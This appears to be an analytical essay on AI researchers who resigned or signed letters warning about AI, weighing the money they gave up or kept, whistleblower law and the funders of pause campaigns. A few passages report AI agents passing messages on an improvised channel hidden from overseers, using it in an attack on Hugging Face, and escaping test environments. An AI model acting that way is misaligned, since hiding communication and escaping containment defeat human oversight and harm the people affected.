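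Kokotajlo's refusal is still good evidence of what he believed if he expected to lose the shares, and he probably did. OpenAI says it never carried out the threat, but he probably didn't know that because of the secrecy clause. In a comment on 11 May, a week before the company backed down, he wrote of the shares as something he had given up.

A desire for status does not explain the refusal very well either. His posts in April announced his departure without mentioning the shares, and someone who gave up $2 million to be admired would presumably have told people. TIME put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI that September, and he now leads the AI Futures Project, but he can hardly have counted on either. A critic could more plausibly say that signing would have hurt his career. Some people in his field argued at the time that nobody who had signed such an agreement should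 lead an AI safety organisation, particularly one that works on policy. If he expected others to take that view, his net loss from refusing was smaller than the value of the shares.

The refusal is weaker evidence about the size of the danger. Kokotajlo wrote in May that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say about OpenAI and was a bit scared of media attention. He was giving up money to stay free to criticise the company later. Someone might do that because they expect a catastrophe, think the company is badly run, or find it wrong to sell their silence, and his public statements suggest all three motives.

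### The letter of 4 June 2024

Less than two weeks after the memo, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Kokotajlo helped organise the letter, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
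| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

Five of the 13 were therefore current employees, and only one of those five, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name.

The signers list risks that range from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction. They say that AI companies know a great deal about these risks that the public does not, and have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They doubt that unusual company structures, such as OpenAI's non-profit board, can change this. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much, they add, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. They ask companies to commit to four principles:

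1. A company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested shares.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

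The signers accept that employees should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that the company also pointed to its anonymous hotline and its safety committee. The hotline was about two months old, and OpenAI had set up the committee only in late May. A Google spokesman declined to comment.

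Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, made the most pointed objection. He thought the fourth principle would let safety staff publish secrets whenever they saw fit, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues invited her to discuss launches even though they knew she might delay one. Mowshowitz found the first three principles reasonable but agreed with Achiam that the fourth went too far.

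Achiam also wrote that employees who worried about AI had always been free to say so in public, with the support of company leaders, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. Mowshowitz doubted that they were that free. But if Achiam was broadly right, employees risked very little by warning about AI in general, and took a serious risk only if they criticised their employer or revealed its secrets. A general warning would then be weak evidence that the employee believed it, which helps the critics of AI warnings.

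### A request for permission to speak

People who think catastrophe is likely have a reason to want these protections, and so do people who are unsure. Lessig compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools, which a parent can want without suspecting a fire. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build such powerful systems had to earn the public's trust. The letter is therefore weak evidence for any particular danger, and its signatories didn't ask anyone to stop building AI.

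The letter also made few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in the accompanying New York Times article. Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first, but later confirmed that it had run a test without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signers said so little. Kokotajlo had refused to sign anything when he left OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality he had promised when he joined. That is a fair excuse, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the signers were withholding evidence or had none.

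The letter is better evidence about the companies. Four OpenAI employees endorsed it anonymously, a week or two after their employer had apologised for its treatment of critics. They evidently did not trust the apology. They were also a tiny minority, about 0.5% of staff, given that OpenAI had 770 employees the previous November.

Seven months earlier, 738 of those 770 had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Signing served their financial interest, because their shares would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. Aschenbrenner, who did not sign, says there was pressure to sign. The difference between 738 signatures on that letter and four on the right-to-warn letter probably reflects what was safe and profitable to sign as much as what people believed.

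The signers had a financial interest in the letter, because its first principle would protect former employees' shares. But OpenAI had already promised most of what they asked for on that point, so the letter can't have gained them much money. The other three principles would help people who speak up in the future and place some burden on the companies.

The signers directly contradict the interest account's first assumption, that the payer gains from alarm. They say that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight and can't all be relied on to share what they know. Both claims could be true of the same company if it likes vague talk of danger but dislikes anyone checking. Because the signers had worked inside these companies, their view of the incentives deserves more weight than an outsider's, but they gave no documents or figures to support it.

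### Later briefs and letters

Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Lessig represented them too. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots and the mission that had drawn them there. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about the exit agreements. OpenAI said that Musk, who owns a competing AI company, was trying to slow it down for his own benefit. In May 2026 a jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the former employees were right.

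At the time, OpenAI wanted to restructure and remove the cap on investors' profits. That would make its shares more valuable, so any of the twelve who still held shares were arguing against their own financial interest. It isn't publicly known how many still held shares.

The same month, former OpenAI employees joined academics and campaigners in an open letter called "Not For Private Gain", which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. The attorneys general allowed it that October, after securing 20 concessions. In a follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the outcome a major loss for the public but values one concession highly, a rule that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. The chair of the safety committee has testified that the committee formally asked for two models to be delayed and met no resistance.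 But the campaign found no public evidence that the non-profit employs anyone specifically to oversee the company. OpenAI also had not named a second director who sits only on the non-profit's board, which it had to do within a year.

Unlike a forecast of catastrophe, claims like these are easy to check, whatever the motives of the people who make them.

Employees' letters in 2026 came closer to asking for limits on their own employers. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI publicly backed Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. OpenAI also has a Pentagon contract, so its employees were supporting limits that could cost it business. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government help to prepare for a slowdown. A slowdown could reduce the value of its signers' shares.

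But the letter asks only for the option of a slowdown, and each signer took a smaller risk than the four anonymous employees of 2024 would have taken by giving their names. A company can easily punish one critic, but it can't dismiss hundreds of engineers without damaging itself. A lone refusal like Kokotajlo's is therefore better evidence of strong conviction than a signature on a mass letter, though the letter is good evidence that a view is widespread.

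### Whistleblower law in California and Congress

OpenAI's change of policy in 2024 was voluntary. AIWI quotes the legal publication Lawfare, which observed that the law still allowed OpenAI or any other AI company to propose equally broad agreements. That July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that the agreements illegally stopped employees from reporting to regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman about it. The SEC has not said publicly whether it took any action.

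California has since passed SB 53, a 2025 AI safety law that protects employees who report a developer's activities if they have reasonable cause to believe those activities pose a catastrophic risk. The employees do not have to prove that they were right. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the employer has to prove that it would have done the same without the report. Courts can also order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues.

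The protection is narrower than the signers of the 2024 letter wanted. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety risks, when they report to the authorities or within the company. It does little for an engineer in another department, or for a safety researcher who goes straight to a newspaper.

Congress has not passed an equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would ban retaliation for good-faith reports about AI risks, make agreements that prevent such reports unenforceable, and let employees take their case to federal court instead of private arbitration. Employees who won could receive double their lost pay. The bill was still before Congress in mid-2026 and will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

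By January 2026 OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, though AIWI thinks the company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding. Anthropic used non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements until 2024. In an index the Future of Life Institute published in January 2026, Anthropic was the only company to get full marks for stating that such agreements cannot prevent reports about safety, while Meta and xAI scored zero.

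### What the silence of other employees means

AI companies could be as reckless as their critics say even if few of their employees speak up. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied a comparable case, fraud at large American companies, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed more of the frauds than the SEC or the companies' auditors did. But people other than employees exposed most of them, although some employees must usually have known. Most employees who came forward under their own names lost their jobs or suffered at work in some other way.

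So employees often stay silent even when they have something to report. They came forward more often in health care, where the government is a large customer and whistleblowers can claim part of the money it recovers. Financial interest can therefore prompt true reports as well as exaggerated ones. But fraud is already illegal, and an employee who finds it can often produce documents. An AI researcher who fears a future catastrophe may have no crime or news to reveal, so the study probably understates how reluctant such a person would be.

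How much we can infer from silence depends on how free people are to speak. Suppose a company has 100 former safety researchers who decide independently whether to criticise it. If they privately think it reckless, each has a 2% chance of saying so in public. If they think it careful, each has a 0.2% chance of criticising it anyway. The chance that none of them criticises it is 13% in the first case and 82% in the second. Silence is about six times as likely if they think the company is careful, so it is fairly reassuring.

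Suppose a lifelong ban on criticism cuts each person's chance of speaking to a twentieth of what it was. The chance of hearing nothing becomes 90% if they think the company reckless and 99% if they think it careful. The ratio falls from about 6 to 1.1, so silence is almost no evidence of what they think. Former OpenAI employees were in roughly this position until May 2024.

Their silence since then means more, but money was never the only thing keeping people quiet. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, had signed OpenAI's agreement and later sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, she says that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. OpenAI's reversal left in place three things that she thought did more to discourage criticism of AI companies: confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power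 to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to remain neutral experts.

People may also stay silent because they do not understand what they are seeing. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May 2026 that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. Nobody understood what this meant until after agents had used such a channel in the attack on Hugging Face that July. A whistleblower protection law would not have helped that team warn anyone, because they did not yet know they had anything to report.

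## Researchers who resigned and warned: what they gave up and kept

Kokotajlo said how much of his family's wealth he was risking. Most other researchers who left AI companies and gave a warning have not said what they risked, so it is harder to tell what they gave up. The table covers six people who left and one, Evan Hubinger, who endorsed a colleague's warning and kept his job.

| Person | Post and date of leaving | Main warning | Accused the employer? | Money given up | Money kept | Later gains |
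|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Researcher at Google, May 2023 | AI may escape human control | No | Salary, amount unknown | Unknown, but probably shares | More fame, though he was already eminent |
| Jan Leike | Joint head of a safety team at OpenAI, May 2024 | OpenAI put products before safety | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Senior post at Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma | Safeguards researcher at Anthropic, February 2026 | The world faces several crises, including AI | Mildly | Unknown | Unknown | Brief attention, income unknown |
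| Joe Benton | Safety researcher at Anthropic, late August 2026 | Companies are racing to build AI they can't control | Only as one of several companies | Unknown | Unknown | Post at the evaluation group METR |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Yes, along with OpenAI | Unvested Anthropic shares, amount unknown | OpenAI shares, amount unknown | Enormous attention, income unknown |
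| David Robinson | Led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October 2026 | OpenAI's culture is "broken" | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science at Anthropic, stayed | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | Said it has no plan yet for superintelligence | None known | His job and any shares he holds | Press attention |

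The public record doesn't show what four of the seven lost or kept. Even the headline that Coxon "gave up his equity" leaves out its value, which could have been $50,000 or $5 million.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon is a 27-year-old from Britain who studied mathematics at Cambridge. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o among other projects, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. At both companies he researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, which gives it most of its abilities. He announced his resignation on 8 September in seven posts on X. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints them in full.

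Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that can improve itself. He said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake; people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a hubristic gamble that no private company should be able to start. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

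Coxon did not claim to have witnessed wrongdoing. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. In an interview with TIME, reproduced in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that no single breakthrough had made him leave; he had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control. An outsider who followed the news could have reached the same conclusion. His admissions make him more believable, but they also mean that his main accusation depends more on his judgement than on anything he saw.

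Coxon has inside knowledge of what his colleagues say in private. According to his posts, many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. This counts against the interest account, because if the warnings were advertising, we would expect executives to exaggerate in public and relax in private. Coxon names nobody, so his report is hard to check, but others support it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly spooked in conversations with its journalists over months. Coxon's statement that the warning was no marketing stunt adds very little, because anyone behind such a stunt would say the same.

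### The shares he lost

Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If his grant was worth, say, $4 million and vested evenly over four years, he would have owned $500,000 of shares by early November had he stayed. He would also have given up the other $3.5 million, but he would have had to work for that, as for his salary.

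The date of Coxon's resignation is more informative than the amount. Anthropic was about to offer shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Somebody who wanted both money and attention had an obvious reason to wait two months and get both. Coxon left anyway, which is fairly good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

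But waiting would also have had a drawback for someone who cared only about attention. Coxon told Wired that his posts got attention mainly because of their timing, since AI systems had recently escaped from several test environments. By November the public might have lost interest. So by giving up shares to speak sooner, he may have reached a larger audience, which he would have wanted whether or not he believed his warnings.

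He also knew less about Anthropic after four months than a colleague would after four years. His criticism of OpenAI draws on much longer experience, although most headlines were about Anthropic.

### The shares he kept

Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he may have a reason to damage Anthropic, its closest rival. A customer or recruit who lost faith in Anthropic might go to OpenAI instead, and an investor might skip Anthropic's listing and wait for OpenAI's.

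Whether he gains overall depends on how much the warning harms the whole industry. Suppose he holds $1 million of OpenAI shares. If his posts drive enough business away from Anthropic to raise OpenAI's value by 1%, he gains $10,000. If they also make strict regulation more likely, and this lowers the value of every AI company by 3%, he loses $30,000, so he is $20,000 worse off.

What he wrote makes an overall loss more likely. He accused both companies, and the ban he mentioned would stop OpenAI as well. He also told TIME that OpenAI had many more people who were there just for the money or hadn't thought about the stakes. A shareholder trying to move customers and recruits to OpenAI would be unlikely to say that. But criticising OpenAI was safer for him than it had been for Kokotajlo, because the company had promised in 2024 not to cancel former employees' vested shares.

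His OpenAI shares are a bigger problem for his answer to the charge of marketing. He was right that he could no longer profit from a higher valuation of Anthropic. But if talk of extinction makes AI companies look powerful, as critics believe, it should also raise the value of OpenAI, which was preparing its own listing at more than $1 trillion. The loss of his Anthropic shares therefore doesn't answer those critics.

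Alarm seems to hurt OpenAI's backers, since SoftBank's shares fell sharply when Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's posts. If Coxon's warning had a similar effect, he stood to lose money on the shares he kept. He could have removed doubt about his motives by selling them, as Beth Barnes did, or by promising to give them away, though nobody has reported how many he holds or whether he had a chance to sell.

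### An audience of 100 million

Coxon's posts had more than 90 million views within a day. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, they had 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI. One person can account for several views. Wikipedia had an article about Coxon the day after he resigned. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* points out that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting anything, so he was clearly trying to reach a large audience.

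Coxon can't have expected this much attention, so most of it does not weaken his resignation as a costly signal. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that among earlier cases, Leike's post had 6.1 million views, and Sharma's, seven months before Coxon's, had about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Given those figures, someone in Coxon's position might have hoped for a few million views and a week of interviews.

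Lichtenberg thinks the public was already primed. Opposition to data centres had grown sharply since February 2026, and in one recent survey 64% of respondents said building them quickly was not a good thing. He also cites Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran, who describe "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of people who saw Coxon's posts is not evidence that he is right or more credible than Sharma.

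His future income is unknown. He told TIME that he hoped to do something like the work of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and told Wired that he might otherwise join an auditor or a regulator. Gizmodo says he will have more choices now than before he resigned, which is surely true. But the kinds of employer he named rarely pay as much as a leading AI company pays its pretraining researchers, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. If he returns to a highly paid job at an AI company within a year or two, his resignation will look like a smaller financial sacrifice than it does now.

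### What the warning cost Anthropic

The warning came at an awkward time for Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that the company would have to list the risk in its prospectus if it were intellectually honest. Bernie Sanders said within a day that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

Amodei did not dispute the accusation. According to paddo, he said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts. A critic could say this response shows that the accusation did not really hurt Anthropic, because a company would fight an accusation that did.

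But Amodei had few other options. Two of his senior researchers had already confirmed much of what Coxon said, and he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Agreeing about the danger could also move the discussion away from the charge most likely to hurt Anthropic, that it was behaving irresponsibly. So his agreement doesn't rule out real damage to the company, though it probably limited that damage.

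### Hinton, Leike, Sharma and Robinson

Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023. The researchers who resigned gave different warnings, not all of them about extinction.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, though he said that the company had acted responsibly. He said he no longer thought that general AI was decades away. He has put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% to 20%.

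Hinton also gave up little money. He was 75 and had worked at Google for ten years, since it bought a small company he had founded with two students. Mills presumes that the researchers who left Google over safety did so after their shares had vested, and this is very probably true of Hinton. But his warning reflected badly on his own work, because he had spent his career developing neural networks and was now telling the world that they might lead to disaster. A critic can answer that calling an invention dangerous also makes it seem important. That suspicion is reasonable about someone who needs recognition, but Hinton had already received most of the honours in his field.

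Jan Leike co-led an OpenAI team that was looking for ways to control AI smarter than people. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Lichtenberg calls this post nearly identical to Coxon's. The two are alike in tone, but Leike was mainly complaining about how one company had treated work he led. He was very well placed to know about that, and his complaint can be true whether or not AI ever threatens anyone's life.

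Within two weeks, Leike had joined Anthropic to do similar work. This gave him a commercial interest in his criticism of OpenAI, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI for safety researchers and presents itself as the more careful company. But someone who sincerely thought OpenAI neglected safety would also have looked for a more careful employer, so the move is little evidence of whether he was sincere. It does show that he didn't sacrifice his career. He may have risked his shares, since OpenAI's exit agreements were still in force when he posted, but it is not public whether he had signed one.

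Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, one of which was AI. He also wrote that people, including those at Anthropic, find it hard to let their values govern what they do, but he did not accuse the company of anything specific. He said he might study poetry, which would not let him profit from alarm about AI, so material interest is a poor explanation for his letter. But the letter is also poor evidence about AI, because little of it concerned AI in particular.

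David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The public learns about the safety of OpenAI's models largely from the reports Robinson worked on, so his opinion of the company deserves some weight even though his finances are unknown.

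Leike and Robinson left OpenAI more than two years apart and made similar complaints about it. Robinson must have known what Leike had said, so their accounts are not fully independent, but together they are fairly strong evidence of a lasting problem at the company. They are much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. Among the people who resigned, only Hinton, Benton and Coxon warned mainly of a catastrophe caused by AI.

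### Hubinger's agreement with Coxon

Within a day of Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best. But he said it did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system pursue what people intend, and was not clearly on track to get one.

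Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, agreed in a personal capacity. He wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees are generally more worried. This is consistent with either side of the dispute about interest. Senior employees usually hold more shares, so they gain more if alarm raises the share price and lose more if alarm lowers it. They also tend to have joined earlier, when Anthropic was small and attracted mostly people who were already worried.

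Hubinger doesn't seem to have suffered for his statement. He kept his job, and his chief executive was soon agreeing with Coxon too. His figure of 10% is therefore much weaker evidence of what he believes than a resignation would have been. His remark that Anthropic has no plan was riskier, because the company was weeks away from asking investors to trust it. If he held shares, as a long-serving employee probably would, the remark put his own money at some risk.

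Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, gives a different reason to believe him. He writes that Hubinger means what he says and has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. Benton is hardly neutral about his former manager's character, but he had already left the company when he wrote this, and anyone can check the dates of Hubinger's early work.

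The Next Web observes that Hubinger's figure is one person's estimate of something that has never happened, and that many serious researchers put the chance far lower. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. So Hubinger is more worried than most researchers, but not wildly so.

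### Why someone might warn and stay

Readers may reasonably ask why Hubinger still works in the industry if he thinks it has a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

Hubinger may doubt the danger more than he admits, but nothing obliged him to give a number, and he has worked on the problem for years. He could also believe the figure and still expect things to go well, since a 10% chance of disaster leaves up to a 90% chance of avoiding it. Many people accept a smaller risk than that in dangerous jobs such as mining, but they mostly risk their own lives, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers everyone's. So his decision to stay isn't good evidence that he disbelieves the number, only that he doesn't think it obliges him to leave.

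Another explanation is that Hubinger believes he can reduce the danger from inside. Coxon's research made models more capable, while Hubinger's team works on keeping them safe. Someone who thinks capable models are dangerous could consistently refuse the first job and keep the second. The Next Web presents the two as following the same reasoning to opposite answers, but they may agree about nearly everything, including what each of them should do.

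Hubinger may also be attached to his colleagues, standing and pay. Readers can't rule this out from his posts, and he might not know himself. Anthropic's share listing offers a partial test. Companies usually bar employees from selling shares for several months after a listing. If many safety researchers leave soon after they can sell, the money was probably keeping them there. If they stay once they are rich enough never to work again, money was probably not their main reason, although they may still value their standing or their colleagues.

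Coxon suggests a less flattering explanation. Before he resigned, he talked to many colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry was taking serious risks. He told TIME that people stayed because they had more or less accepted that the race would happen, and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. On this account, they believed in the danger but thought leaving would change nothing.

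### Bengio's call to leave

In an October 2026 open letter for the newsletter Transformer, Yoshua Bengio told researchers who put safety first that they had a choice and should leave the leading AI companies (Bengio, 2026).

He began by admitting that for years he had played down colleagues' arguments that their research might be unsafe, because he wanted to carry on with work he loved. He calls this motivated reasoning and says he could no longer keep it up after ChatGPT came out. He evidently suspects that many of his readers are now doing the same.

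He admits there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources the public doesn't have. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also thinks chief executives are unpromising people to persuade. Altman and Amodei had just given speeches to the United Nations Security Council very similar to his own. If they already agree about the danger and still race because of shareholders, profits and competitors, an employee achieves nothing by convincing them again.

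Bengio also rejects each company's belief that it has to win because only it would use the technology morally. If three companies each believe they are the most responsible, at least two are mistaken, and their employees have no obvious way to tell which ones.

Bengio has an interest in the answer. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes in his letter that it lacks time and people like his readers. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he hoped to secure billions more. He needs researchers to resign from AI companies, although he doesn't need those companies' shares to rise. His confession also weakens his case somewhat. If love of his work misled him for decades about his old research, it could mislead him about the new research too, and he writes that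 he has never been more confident of being on the right path.

### The case for remaining

The people who remain had given most of their reasons before Bengio wrote. He had reported one himself in January, when he told Fortune (2026) that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. Individual researchers reason similarly. Benton writes that many he knows feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. Carlsmith had also joined Anthropic for the good he might do there.

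A company may replace safety researchers who resign with people less likely to object to a dangerous release. Suppose it has 50 safety researchers, 30 of whom would object. Twenty of the 30 follow Bengio's advice and leave. The company replaces all 20, but only one in five of the new researchers would object. It still has 50 safety researchers, but only 14 would object.

This assumes that the company can easily find replacements. If it can't, 20 resignations in the same month might force it to delay the release, and they would attract attention. One researcher who leaves alone has no such power, so Bengio's appeal to everyone at once makes more sense than the same advice given to one person in private.

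The example also assumes that the company listens to objections, and the record on that is mixed. Leike led a safety team at OpenAI and still complained that he couldn't get the computing power he needed. But somebody inside OpenAI had to run the tests that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and the chair of its safety committee says the committee met no resistance when it asked for delays. People inside can evidently stop a particular model, but there is much less evidence that they can change the company's overall pace, which is what Bengio cares about most.

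Coxon had more political influence in the two days after he resigned than in three years as an employee. Senators from both parties responded, and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Amodei called for a slowdown within the week, although he gave other reasons. Yet Coxon might have had less effect if everyone who agreed with him had already left. A company can easily describe a former employee of four months as inexperienced or disgruntled, but it could hardly do so after its own head of alignment science had publicly confirmed what he said.

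The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that Coxon urged his colleagues to think twice about their work and suggested that they might "call for different conditions". He did not tell them to leave, and an employee can call for different conditions without resigning, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had done in July.

Benton chose something in between, a job at METR, where he will assess the risks of AI companies' systems without being on their payroll. He doubts politicians will restrain the companies while nobody outside can see what they are building. He wants the companies to disclose more about their progress, report accidents and near misses, and submit to independent checks. Outside evaluators don't lose shares by announcing bad news. But the companies decide how much to show them unless the law gives them a right to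 look, so Benton may have given up some of the access that Bengio considers the best reason to stay.

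## Campaigns to halt AI development and funders who own AI shares

A researcher who resigns to warn about AI gives up their own salary. The staff of a campaign to halt AI development usually keep theirs, and if they succeed, the loss falls on whoever owns shares in the companies that have to stop. So only the behaviour of donors who own such shares could count against the view that people inflate warnings out of self-interest. If a campaign's donors have no money in AI, the campaign isn't arguing against its funders' financial interests, however drastic its demands are.

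### Who pays for the main campaigns

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the March 2023 letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of their largest models for six months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. PauseAI organises protests and volunteers in several countries through a Dutch foundation. PauseAI US is a separate sister organisation. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies politicians for a ban like the one MIRI wants.

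FLI's money came mostly from cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth more than $600 million, and he isn't known to own a large stake in any leading AI company. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI. Because of Buterin's gift, FLI has little need to please other donors. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), a private donor's review of such groups, lists FLI among good organisations that are not short of money.

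The other campaigns rely more on shareholders. Many of their grants pass through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects and assesses applications on behalf of wealthy donors. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. He and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. In the fund's 2026 round, Tallinn was due to give $1,017,000 to PauseAI's global organisation and $38,000 to its German branch, and Moskovitz was due to give the global organisation another $480,000. The year before, Tallinn had promised MIRI up to $1,607,000.

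The fund's list has no entry for PauseAI US or ControlAI between 2022 and 2026, but Tallinn may still have supported them. He has said about half of his giving is missing from that list. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has named FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among her funders.

| Campaign | Known donors | The donors' stakes in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Buterin, by far the largest; Musk in 2015 | Buterin: none known. Musk: xAI, founded after his gift |
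| MIRI | Tallinn, among others | Early investor in Anthropic |
| PauseAI Global | Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others | Early investors in Anthropic |
| PauseAI US | FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Elmore, and other donors | Anthropic, if the fund's money was Tallinn's |
| ControlAI | None in the fund's list | Unknown |

So only MIRI and PauseAI Global are clearly campaigning against the financial interests of people who fund them. FLI is the richest of the five and probably the best known, but its wealth is almost no evidence of whether AI shareholders will fund warnings that could ruin them.

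### Jaan Tallinn's investments and gifts

Tallinn has long invested in AI companies while supporting AI safety advocacy. He was an early investor in DeepMind and a co-founder of FLI. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, and two years later he signed FLI's letter calling for a pause.

He describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and says that Moskovitz and FLI have behaved similarly, though he doesn't say what FLI owns. He gives three reasons for the policy. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so refusing to invest would not have stopped them. He gives away more when he is richer. And his gifts are needed more if AI progresses quickly, which is when AI shares should do well.

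His view that Anthropic didn't need him is plausible. He thinks venture capitalists would otherwise have funded the company from the start, perhaps on better terms for its founders, who preferred investors less focused on profit. But he concedes that the names of safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first employees. If so, a venture capitalist's money would not have fully replaced his.

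Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has taken part in debates about AI risk for decades, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or get involved in work he thought increased the danger. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn accepts that the point about approval is fair. It made him hesitate at the time, and he discussed it with Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still can't see that the world would clearly be better if he had declined to invest.

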